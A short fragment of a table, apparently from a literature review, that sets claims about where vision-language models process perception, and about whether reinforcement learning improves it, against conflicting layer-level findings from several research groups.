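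| Perception sits mainly in early layers | Chen and colleagues, in LLaVA | Shi and colleagues: text reading needs layers 20 to 23 of 28; Zhou and colleagues: a count affects the answer mainly from layer 27 of 36 | In conflict, except perhaps for simple recognition |
| Reinforcement learning does not improve perception | Li and colleagues' exchanged blocks, with one exception | Zhang and colleagues: counts become easier to read in the backbone | In conflict, with different training tasks |
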